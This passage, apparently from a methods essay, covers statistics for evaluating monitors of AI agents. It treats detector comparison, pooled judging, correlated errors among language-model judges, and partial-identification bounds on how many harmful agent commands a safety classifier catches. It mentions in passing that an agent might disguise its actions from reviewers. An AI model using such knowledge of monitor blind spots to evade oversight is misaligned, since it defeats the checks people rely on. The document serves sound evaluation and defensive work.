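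Reviewers can find how many more harmful decisions one detector caught than the other by labelling only the decisions on which they disagree. Auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that auto mode missed, so auto mode caught 794 more. The 137 that both caught add equally to both totals, so they don't change the difference. Labelling only disagreements is valid for comparing two detectors, but not for revising one system's overall score, as discrepant analysis does.

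The number of disagreements also determines how much a paired comparison can show. If two detectors are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. If five disagreements all favour the same detector, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3%. With six, it is 3.1%. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, therefore notes that a test at the 5% level needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction.

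Sethi ran into this limit when testing methods for correcting a language model's answers. The model got only four of 60 arithmetic problems wrong. Even a perfect method could only have fixed those four, which would give a p-value of 0.125, so no useful method could have produced a statistically significant result. Detecting a true improvement of five percentage points 80% of the time would have required 157 problems.

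The same limit applies to a new version of a permission classifier. Suppose the old version missed nine of Anthropic's 52 real overreaching actions. To be significantly better, the new version would have to catch at least six of those nine and still catch everything the old one caught. If it missed one action that the old version caught, it would have to catch eight of the nine. If the old version misses fewer than six cases in a test set, that test set can't show that a new version is significantly better, though it can show that it is worse.

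### Pooled judging in search evaluation

Search researchers have long compared systems without reading every document in a collection. In pooled judging, several systems run the same query, assessors judge the top documents from each, and everything outside this pool counts as irrelevant. The TREC Legal Track's organisers made much the same assumption at first.

For the tester study, the pool would be the 943 commands that at least one detector caught. Auto mode's recall within the pool is 99.4% and the testers' is 15.2%. Both figures are too high, but their ratio is still 6.6 because they share a denominator.

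Reusing a pool to evaluate a new detector can give misleading results. Suppose the new detector catches 900 of the 943 pooled commands and 60 of the 110 that both earlier detectors missed. It has caught 960 commands, more than auto mode, but its recall within the old pool is only 95.4%, and its 60 new catches count as false alarms. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to add the commands the new detector flags to the pool and have reviewers label them.

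Combining more sources does not guarantee a representative pool either. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) measures how many known software vulnerabilities AI agents find. The vulnerabilities came from bug bounties, hired penetration testers and internal engineers, and each source tends to find some kinds more than others. Flaws that all three tend to miss are underrepresented in the pool, regardless of how well the agents detect them.

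An evaluator can use capture-recapture to estimate how many items a pool is missing. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies this method to two authors who search the same set of papers for a literature survey. The estimate depends on the searches being independent, but authors who use the same keywords tend to miss the same papers.

### Latent class models for noisy labellers

Capture-recapture needs someone to confirm every catch. Latent class models don't, because they treat the true status of each decision as unknown. Dawid and Skene published a widely used version in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that their model estimates the share of cases in each class and each judge's error rates, assuming that the judges' errors are independent given the true label.

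With three labellers and two classes, the probability of a particular set of verdicts is

*h* × P₁P₂P₃ + (1 − *h*) × Q₁Q₂Q₃.

Here *h* is the share of decisions that are harmful, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities that each labeller gives its observed verdict on a harmful decision. Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the same probabilities for a harmless decision. If the intervention is one of the labellers, its estimated sensitivity is the estimate of the catch rate.

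The usual algorithm starts with a guess at each decision's label, such as the majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate the labellers' error rates, then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each decision is harmful. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. Labellers who often agree with the others get more weight.

The method can work only if the data provide at least as many independent facts as there are unknowns. Three labellers produce eight possible patterns of verdicts, whose shares add up to one, so there are seven independent facts. There are also seven unknowns (the harmful share and two error rates per labeller). Two labellers provide only three facts for five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two labellers can be enough if they judge two populations with different shares of harm and have the same error rates in both, which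 gives six facts and six unknowns. For agents, the populations could be sessions on production systems and sessions on test systems, though a labeller might well make different mistakes on each. The labellers must also be better than chance, since otherwise there is no way to determine which class is the harmful one.

When labellers' errors are dependent, the model can fit the data well and still give wrong estimates. Suppose three labellers each recognise 90% of 400 harmful decisions, independently of one another, but treat another 100 harmful decisions exactly as they treat harmless ones. The model then fits perfectly with 400 harmful decisions and a sensitivity of 90% for each labeller. The true sensitivity is about 72%, because the model counts the other 100 decisions, which labellers don't tend to flag, as harmless.

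Language models are especially likely to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to common training data, model families and later training. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39. The effective number of independent votes is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 reference labels might be wrong, but half of the shared errors were of the same kind, in which the models reported a contradiction where the reference label indicated none.

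Mixing different kinds of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with two specialised judging models from different vendors and found that errors were correlated across the two kinds. Its data cannot separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

Without independence, Dawid and Skene's method cannot support a single estimate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows language models' errors to depend on each other in any way, so it derives only a range of possible values. More model labels will not narrow that range to a point, but a random sample with trusted human labels can show whether the models all miss the same kinds of harm. In the example with 100 unrecognised harms, one in five harmful decisions in such a sample would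 be of a kind that all three labellers treat as harmless.

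## Bounding the catch rate

An evaluator who cannot defend assumptions about independence or missing labels can still work out which catch rates are consistent with the log. Economists call this partial identification because the data and stated assumptions narrow a quantity to a range rather than a single value. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) first asks what the data imply on their own, then how much each added assumption narrows the range.

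### The range without assumptions

Let *C* be the number of confirmed catches, *M* the confirmed misses, *F* the blocked decisions without a label and *A* the allowed decisions without one. If *f* of the *F* and *a* of the *A* are harmful, then

catch rate = (*C* + *f*) / (*C* + *f* + *M* + *a*).

Each hidden catch raises the rate and each hidden miss lowers it. The rate is therefore lowest if *f* = 0 and *a* = *A*, and highest if *f* = *F* and *a* = 0:

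lowest = *C* / (*C* + *M* + *A*)

highest = (*C* + *F*) / (*C* + *F* + *M*)

Suppose the reviewers in the running example had picked their 2,000 allowed decisions by hand instead of at random, and again found two misses. They labelled every blocked decision, so *C* = 400, *M* = 2, *F* = 0 and *A* = 97,500. The catch rate is between 400 / 97,902 (0.4%) and 400 / 402 (99.5%). This range is valid however the reviewers chose the decisions, but it is nearly useless because almost every decision was allowed and never read. The 2,000 reviews raised the lower end only from 0.400% to 0.409%.

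Manski shows that the range for a simple share, such as the harmful share of the allowed decisions, is exactly as wide as the unlabelled share, which is 98 percentage points here. A catch rate needs a different formula because the missing label determines whether a decision belongs in the denominator.

The range is also wide for the heart scans that Arifin and Yusof analyse. Among the patients without an angiography, 996 had a positive scan and 1,221 a negative one. The verified patients include 195 catches and five misses, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 13.7% to 99.6%. The corrected estimates given earlier, from 71% to 84%, and the uncorrected 97.5% all lie inside that range.

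*A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003) derives the possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity, which it calls the test ignorance region. It considers the two together because the same unverified patients affect both. In the heart data, specificity could be as low as 3%, but only if every unverified patient with a positive scan is healthy and every one with a negative scan is diseased. Sensitivity would then be 13.7%, so a specificity of 3% cannot occur with a sensitivity of 99.6%.

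### Narrowing the range

The next table adds assumptions about the 97,500 unreviewed decisions in the running example. Each row stands alone.

| Assumption about the unreviewed decisions | Lowest catch rate | Highest catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| At most 3,000 could have broken the rule | 12% | 99.5% |
| At most 0.5% are harmful | 45% | 99.5% |
| Harm is no more common than among reviewed decisions | 80% | 99.5% |
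| Harm is between a third and three times as common as among reviewed decisions | 58% | 92% |
| Harm is exactly as common as among reviewed decisions | 80% | 80% |

An evaluator may be able to justify the cap of 3,000 from the log. If the rule forbids deletions and only 3,000 of the unread commands could have deleted anything, the others cannot be misses. The evaluator still needs to check that no harmless-looking script calls a deletion tool.

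A cap on the harmful share needs evidence about the unread decisions. If reviewers read 600 of them at random and found no missed harmful decisions, the rule of three would support the 0.5% cap with 95% confidence. Those reviews would raise the lower bound on the catch rate to about 45%, whereas 2,000 hand-picked reviews hardly changed it. Last year's audit is weaker evidence for a cap.

It is reasonable to assume that harm is no more common among unreviewed decisions than among reviewed ones if the reviewers chose commands that looked suspicious and their suspicions were better than chance. The assumption fails if they preferred short commands because long scripts take more time to read, or if the agent disguised what it was doing.

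The last two rows use a sensitivity factor, *k*, which is the harmful share of the unreviewed decisions divided by the harmful share of the reviewed ones. Reviewers found two misses in 2,000 decisions, so the 97,500 unread ones contain 97.5 × *k* misses and

catch rate = 400 / (402 + 97.5 × *k*).

The rate is 92% with *k* = 1/3 and 58% with *k* = 3. Setting *k* to 1 means assuming that labels are missing at random, given the verdict. Manski points out that assumptions about the distribution of missing outcomes are not refutable, so we cannot use the log to disprove this one.

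Zhou's method instead varies how much more likely harmful decisions are to be labelled than harmless ones. If harmful decisions are three times as likely to be labelled, *k* is about 1/3, provided harm is rare and reviewers read few decisions.

The plausible range for *k* depends on where the labels came from. In the earlier example with 50 user complaints, 40% of the decisions users complained about were harmful, compared with 0.08% of the other allowed decisions, so *k* was about 1/500. An evaluator who tried only values from 1/3 to 3 would get catch rates below 3%, although the true rate was 80%. A past audit that included both hand-picked and random reviews would be a much better guide to the range.

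*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* limits the difference between the two harmful shares instead of their ratio, and lets the limit vary with the recorded facts about a case. If harm is at most 0.1 percentage points more common among the unreviewed decisions, the catch rate is at least 67%. A limit on the difference also works for a type of command where reviewers found no misses, whereas multiplying by *k* would give zero for any *k*.

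Randomly assigned reviewers can also narrow the range. Suppose two teams each read a random tenth of the allowed decisions. One team finds that 0.1% are harmful and cannot decide on 0.4%, so the true share is between 0.1% and 0.5%. The other finds that 0.3% are harmful and cannot decide on 0.5%, so its range is 0.3% to 0.8%. Apart from sampling error, the true share is the same for both teams, so it must lie between 0.3% and 0.5%, and the catch rate between 45% and 57%. If the ranges did not overlap, the teams must have made mistakes or applied different standards.

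### How much hidden harm would change the conclusion

An evaluator can calculate the value of *k* at which a conclusion fails, rather than choosing limits for *k*. A company that requires a catch rate of at least 75% can set 400 / (402 + 97.5 × *k*) equal to 0.75, which gives *k* = 1.35. The intervention fails this requirement if harm is more than about 1.35 times as common among the unread decisions as among the reviewed ones. It fails a 50% requirement if *k* exceeds about 4.1.

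*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* calls such a value the breakdown level. The paper analyses loan applications at a large Australian bank, which observes defaults only among applicants who received a loan. If we ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants, a credit score would appear more accurate for people with higher incomes. The breakdown level is how large those differences would have to be for this gap in accuracy to disappear. A researcher can then judge whether differences that large are plausible.

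### The unknown labels in a published result

The range can be fairly narrow if few labels are missing compared with the number of catches. Beno's held-out set of tool calls, for example, has 25,484 labels across 23 rules. Of these labels, 1,610 mark hazards and 373 are unknown or excluded.

With examples in its instructions, Jev 1.14 caught 1,581 of the hazards and missed 29, a recall of 98.2%. If all 373 unresolved labels were hazards that Jev missed, its recall would be 1,581 / 1,983, or 79.7%. If they were all hazards that Jev caught, it would be 98.5%. The published 98.2% is near the top of this range because extra catches can hardly raise a recall that is already so high.

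The lower end is probably too pessimistic. Only 6.4% of the known labels are hazards. If the same share of the 373 unresolved labels were hazards and Jev missed them all, its recall would still be about 97%. But the test includes calls that are undecidable by design, and these could be hazards more often than the calls with known labels. If half of the 373 were missed hazards, recall would be 88%.

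Jev's verdicts would narrow the range without any new labels, because a label that Jev flagged cannot turn out to be a miss. Beno's software requested a score on every rule for every call, so Jev must have produced verdicts for the unresolved labels too. The next table shows the range for different numbers of flags.

| Unresolved labels that Jev flagged | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
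| 0 of 373 | 79.7% | 98.2% |
| 100 of 373 | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| 200 of 373 | 88.7% | 98.4% |
| 300 of 373 | 93.9% | 98.5% |

An evaluator should also bound the false-positive rate, because otherwise a classifier would look better just for flagging every doubtful case. Jev flagged 0.83% of the known harmless labels. If it also flagged all 373 unresolved labels and none was a hazard, the rate would rise to 2.4%.

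A comparison between two versions may be reliable even if neither version's recall is known precisely. Jev caught about 143 more hazards with examples than with one-sentence definitions. If the two versions disagreed on fewer than 143 of the cases with unresolved labels, the examples helped, whatever the correct labels are.

### An error budget for wrong labels

Known labels can also be wrong. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995) studies what researchers can learn from data with errors. An earlier version, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), starts from an upper limit on the probability that a data point is wrong. If a fraction *q* of the data points is recorded as having some property, and at most a fraction *λ* of all the data points is wrong, the true fraction is between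 *q* − *λ* and *q* + *λ*, as long as these limits stay between 0 and 1.

For a catch rate, the evaluator can set a budget of *w* wrong labels and look for the most damaging way to spend it. Changing an allowed decision from harmless to harmful turns *C* / (*C* + *M*) into *C* / (*C* + *M* + 1). Changing a catch into a false alarm gives (*C* − 1) / (*C* + *M* − 1), which is higher whenever the catch rate is comfortably above 50%. Overlooked misses therefore do the most damage, and as long as *w* is smaller than *C* − *M*,

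lowest catch rate = *C* / (*C* + *M* + *w*).

Assuming that *w* recorded misses were really harmless gives the highest rate, *C* / (*C* + *M* − *w*), for budgets up to *M*. The table applies both formulas to Jev's 25,111 known labels.

| Wrong labels, at most | Share of known labels | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.05% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| 251 | 1% | 85.0% | 100% |

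The two smaller budgets match how often the labelling models disagreed in Beno's study, but disagreement rates cannot justify a budget because the models may make the same mistakes. To justify one, trusted reviewers would have to check a random sample of labels, and finding no errors in 3,000 would support the 0.1% row. The lowest recall is 78.7% after allowing for both 25 wrong labels and the 373 unresolved ones.

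In an audit, a single wrong label can change the catch rate much more because each sampled decision represents many others. For example, reviewers might read a random 2,000 of the 99,500 allowed decisions and estimate about 100 misses, which gives a catch rate of 80%. If they overlooked one miss in the sample, the estimate should have been about 149 misses, and the catch rate falls to 73%. If they overlooked five, it falls to 53%.

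The limits are tighter if labeling errors are unrelated to the truth. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, calls this contaminated sampling and contrasts it with corrupted sampling, in which errors can depend on the truth. Suppose every allowed decision in the running example has a label, 100 of the labels indicate harm, and at most 0.5% of all the labels are wrong. Under corrupted sampling, every error could be a harmful decision labeled harmless, so there could be as many as 598 misses and the catch rate could be as low as 40%.

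Contaminated sampling assumes that the errors affect harmful decisions no more often than harmless ones. The upper limit on the harmful share is then *q* / (1 − *λ*) instead of *q* + *λ*, so there are at most 100.5 misses and the catch rate is at least 79.9%. This assumption may be reasonable for a software fault that hits batches at random, such as the failed scoring requests in *Emergence World*, but not for reviewers, who overlook harm mostly when it is subtle.

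### When the labeller's error rates are known

Known error rates give a tighter range than a limit on label errors. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible range for a test's performance when researchers know the reference test's sensitivity and specificity but assume nothing about how the two tests' errors are related.

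Suppose a labeller never labels a harmless decision as harmful but recognises only 90% of the harmful ones. In the running example, the labeller finds 400 catches and 100 misses. The total number of harmful decisions is then 500 / 0.9, or about 556, so the labeller overlooked about 56. If the intervention missed all 56, its catch rate is 72%. If it caught them all, they are among the 100 apparent false alarms and the catch rate is 82%. Under the independence assumption, the catch rate is 80%.

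Obradović also considers a "tendency to wrongly agree", where the other test is more likely than not to repeat an error that the reference test makes. Under this assumption, the intervention caught at most half of the 56, and its catch rate is between 72% and 77%. That range excludes the 80% obtained by assuming independence. A tendency to wrongly agree may be the better assumption when the intervention and the labeller are similar language models.

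A range for the labeller's sensitivity is enough to bound the catch rate. If sensitivity is between 80% and 95%, and we don't assume that the intervention and the labeller tend to agree, the catch rate is between 64% and 83%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* estimates how common something is from the same kind of input, using limits on a model's error rates that come from external calibration.

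Obradović applies the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. In the study that supported its emergency authorisation in the United States, the test missed 15.4% of people with a positive laboratory (PCR) result, or 8.3% in the interim data. PCR tests also miss infections. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimates that BinaxNOW missed between 20% and 23.9% of infected people.

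The upper figure assumes that BinaxNOW also missed everyone the laboratory test missed, so its sensitivity is 0.9 × 84.6%, or 76.1%. The lower figure counts people with a positive BinaxNOW result and a negative laboratory result as infected. The range is narrow because there were few such people. Even the lower figure exceeds both published miss rates, and the test may not have met the regulator's initial requirement of 80% sensitivity.

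### Combining sampling error with missing labels

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the uncertainty from labels that reviewers cannot decide. In the running example, suppose that however many allowed decisions the reviewers read, they confirm 0.1% as misses and cannot decide another 0.2%.

| Allowed decisions read at random | Confirmed misses | Undecided | Range from undecided labels alone | 95% interval with sampling error |
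|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 4 | 57% to 80% | 41% to 93% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 40 | 57% to 80% | 53% to 85% |
| 99,500 | 100 | 199 | 57% to 80% | 57% to 80% |

Reading the whole log removes the sampling error completely, yet the interval is still 23 points wide.

The last column extends the range at both ends to allow for sampling error. When the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end, as Imbens and Manski (2004) observe in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. The evaluator can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end and extend each by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. When the range is narrow compared with the sampling error, the multiplier has to rise towards 1.96, and the paper gives an equation for it. In the first row it is about 1.65. As in the earlier audit calculation, the standard errors are on the logit scale,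 and with two misses they are only rough.

This kind of interval has a 95% chance of containing the true catch rate but is less likely to contain the whole range of possible rates. With 1.96 standard errors at each end, the interval in the first row would run from 38% to 94% and contain the whole range about 95% of the time. This wider interval is also safer when few labels are undecided. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) found that Imbens and Manski's final result implicitly relies on an unusually precise estimate of the range's width, and offers alternatives.

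### Are wide ranges useful?

Many researchers object to reporting ranges like these. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski describes this objection as the main source of controversy over partial identification. Researchers have an incentive to report precise figures because the scientific community rewards strong findings and the public wants simple answers. He calls the result "incredible certitude". Applying the miss rate from hand-picked reviews to a whole log would be an example of wishful extrapolation, which is one form of incredible certitude.

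The range from 0.4% to 99.5% includes the possibility that almost all of the agent's commands are harmful. Nobody believes that, which is a good reason to go beyond the first row of the table of assumptions. But it does not justify going straight to the last row, where *k* is exactly 1. That is the simplest value, but Manski says he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

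The intermediate rows are useful because people who disagree about *k* can still agree on part of the answer. If one engineer thinks *k* is at most 1 and another thinks it could be 3, both accept that the catch rate is at least 58%. Whether it meets a 75% requirement depends on whether *k* could exceed 1.35, and a random sample of the unread decisions would help settle that.

The formulas also show which labels are most useful to resolve. Suppose Jev flagged 200 of Beno's 373 unresolved labels and passed the other 173, so its recall is between 88.7% and 98.4%. Resolving the 200 flagged labels would raise the lower end by about one percentage point at most. Resolving the 173 it passed would leave a range at most about one point wide, whatever the answers were. Some of these labels may be easy to resolve, because many of Beno's undecidable calls lack only project facts, such as who owns a repository.

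Labels for calibrating a model judge also need to cover each group of cases in which its error rates may differ. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) allows these rates to differ between 48 groups of agent runs, defined by length, type of task and how heavily the agent used tools. It requires at least five calibration labels for each outcome in a group, and reports an interval when some groups lack them. With 600 calibration labels, the groups that met this requirement contained an average of 21% of the runs under evaluation, and with 4,800 labels they contained 80%. Evaluators should need fewer labels for the same coverage if they choose calibration cases from the groups that lack them. Merging groups would also reduce the number of labels needed, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates across the merged groups, such as short and long runs.
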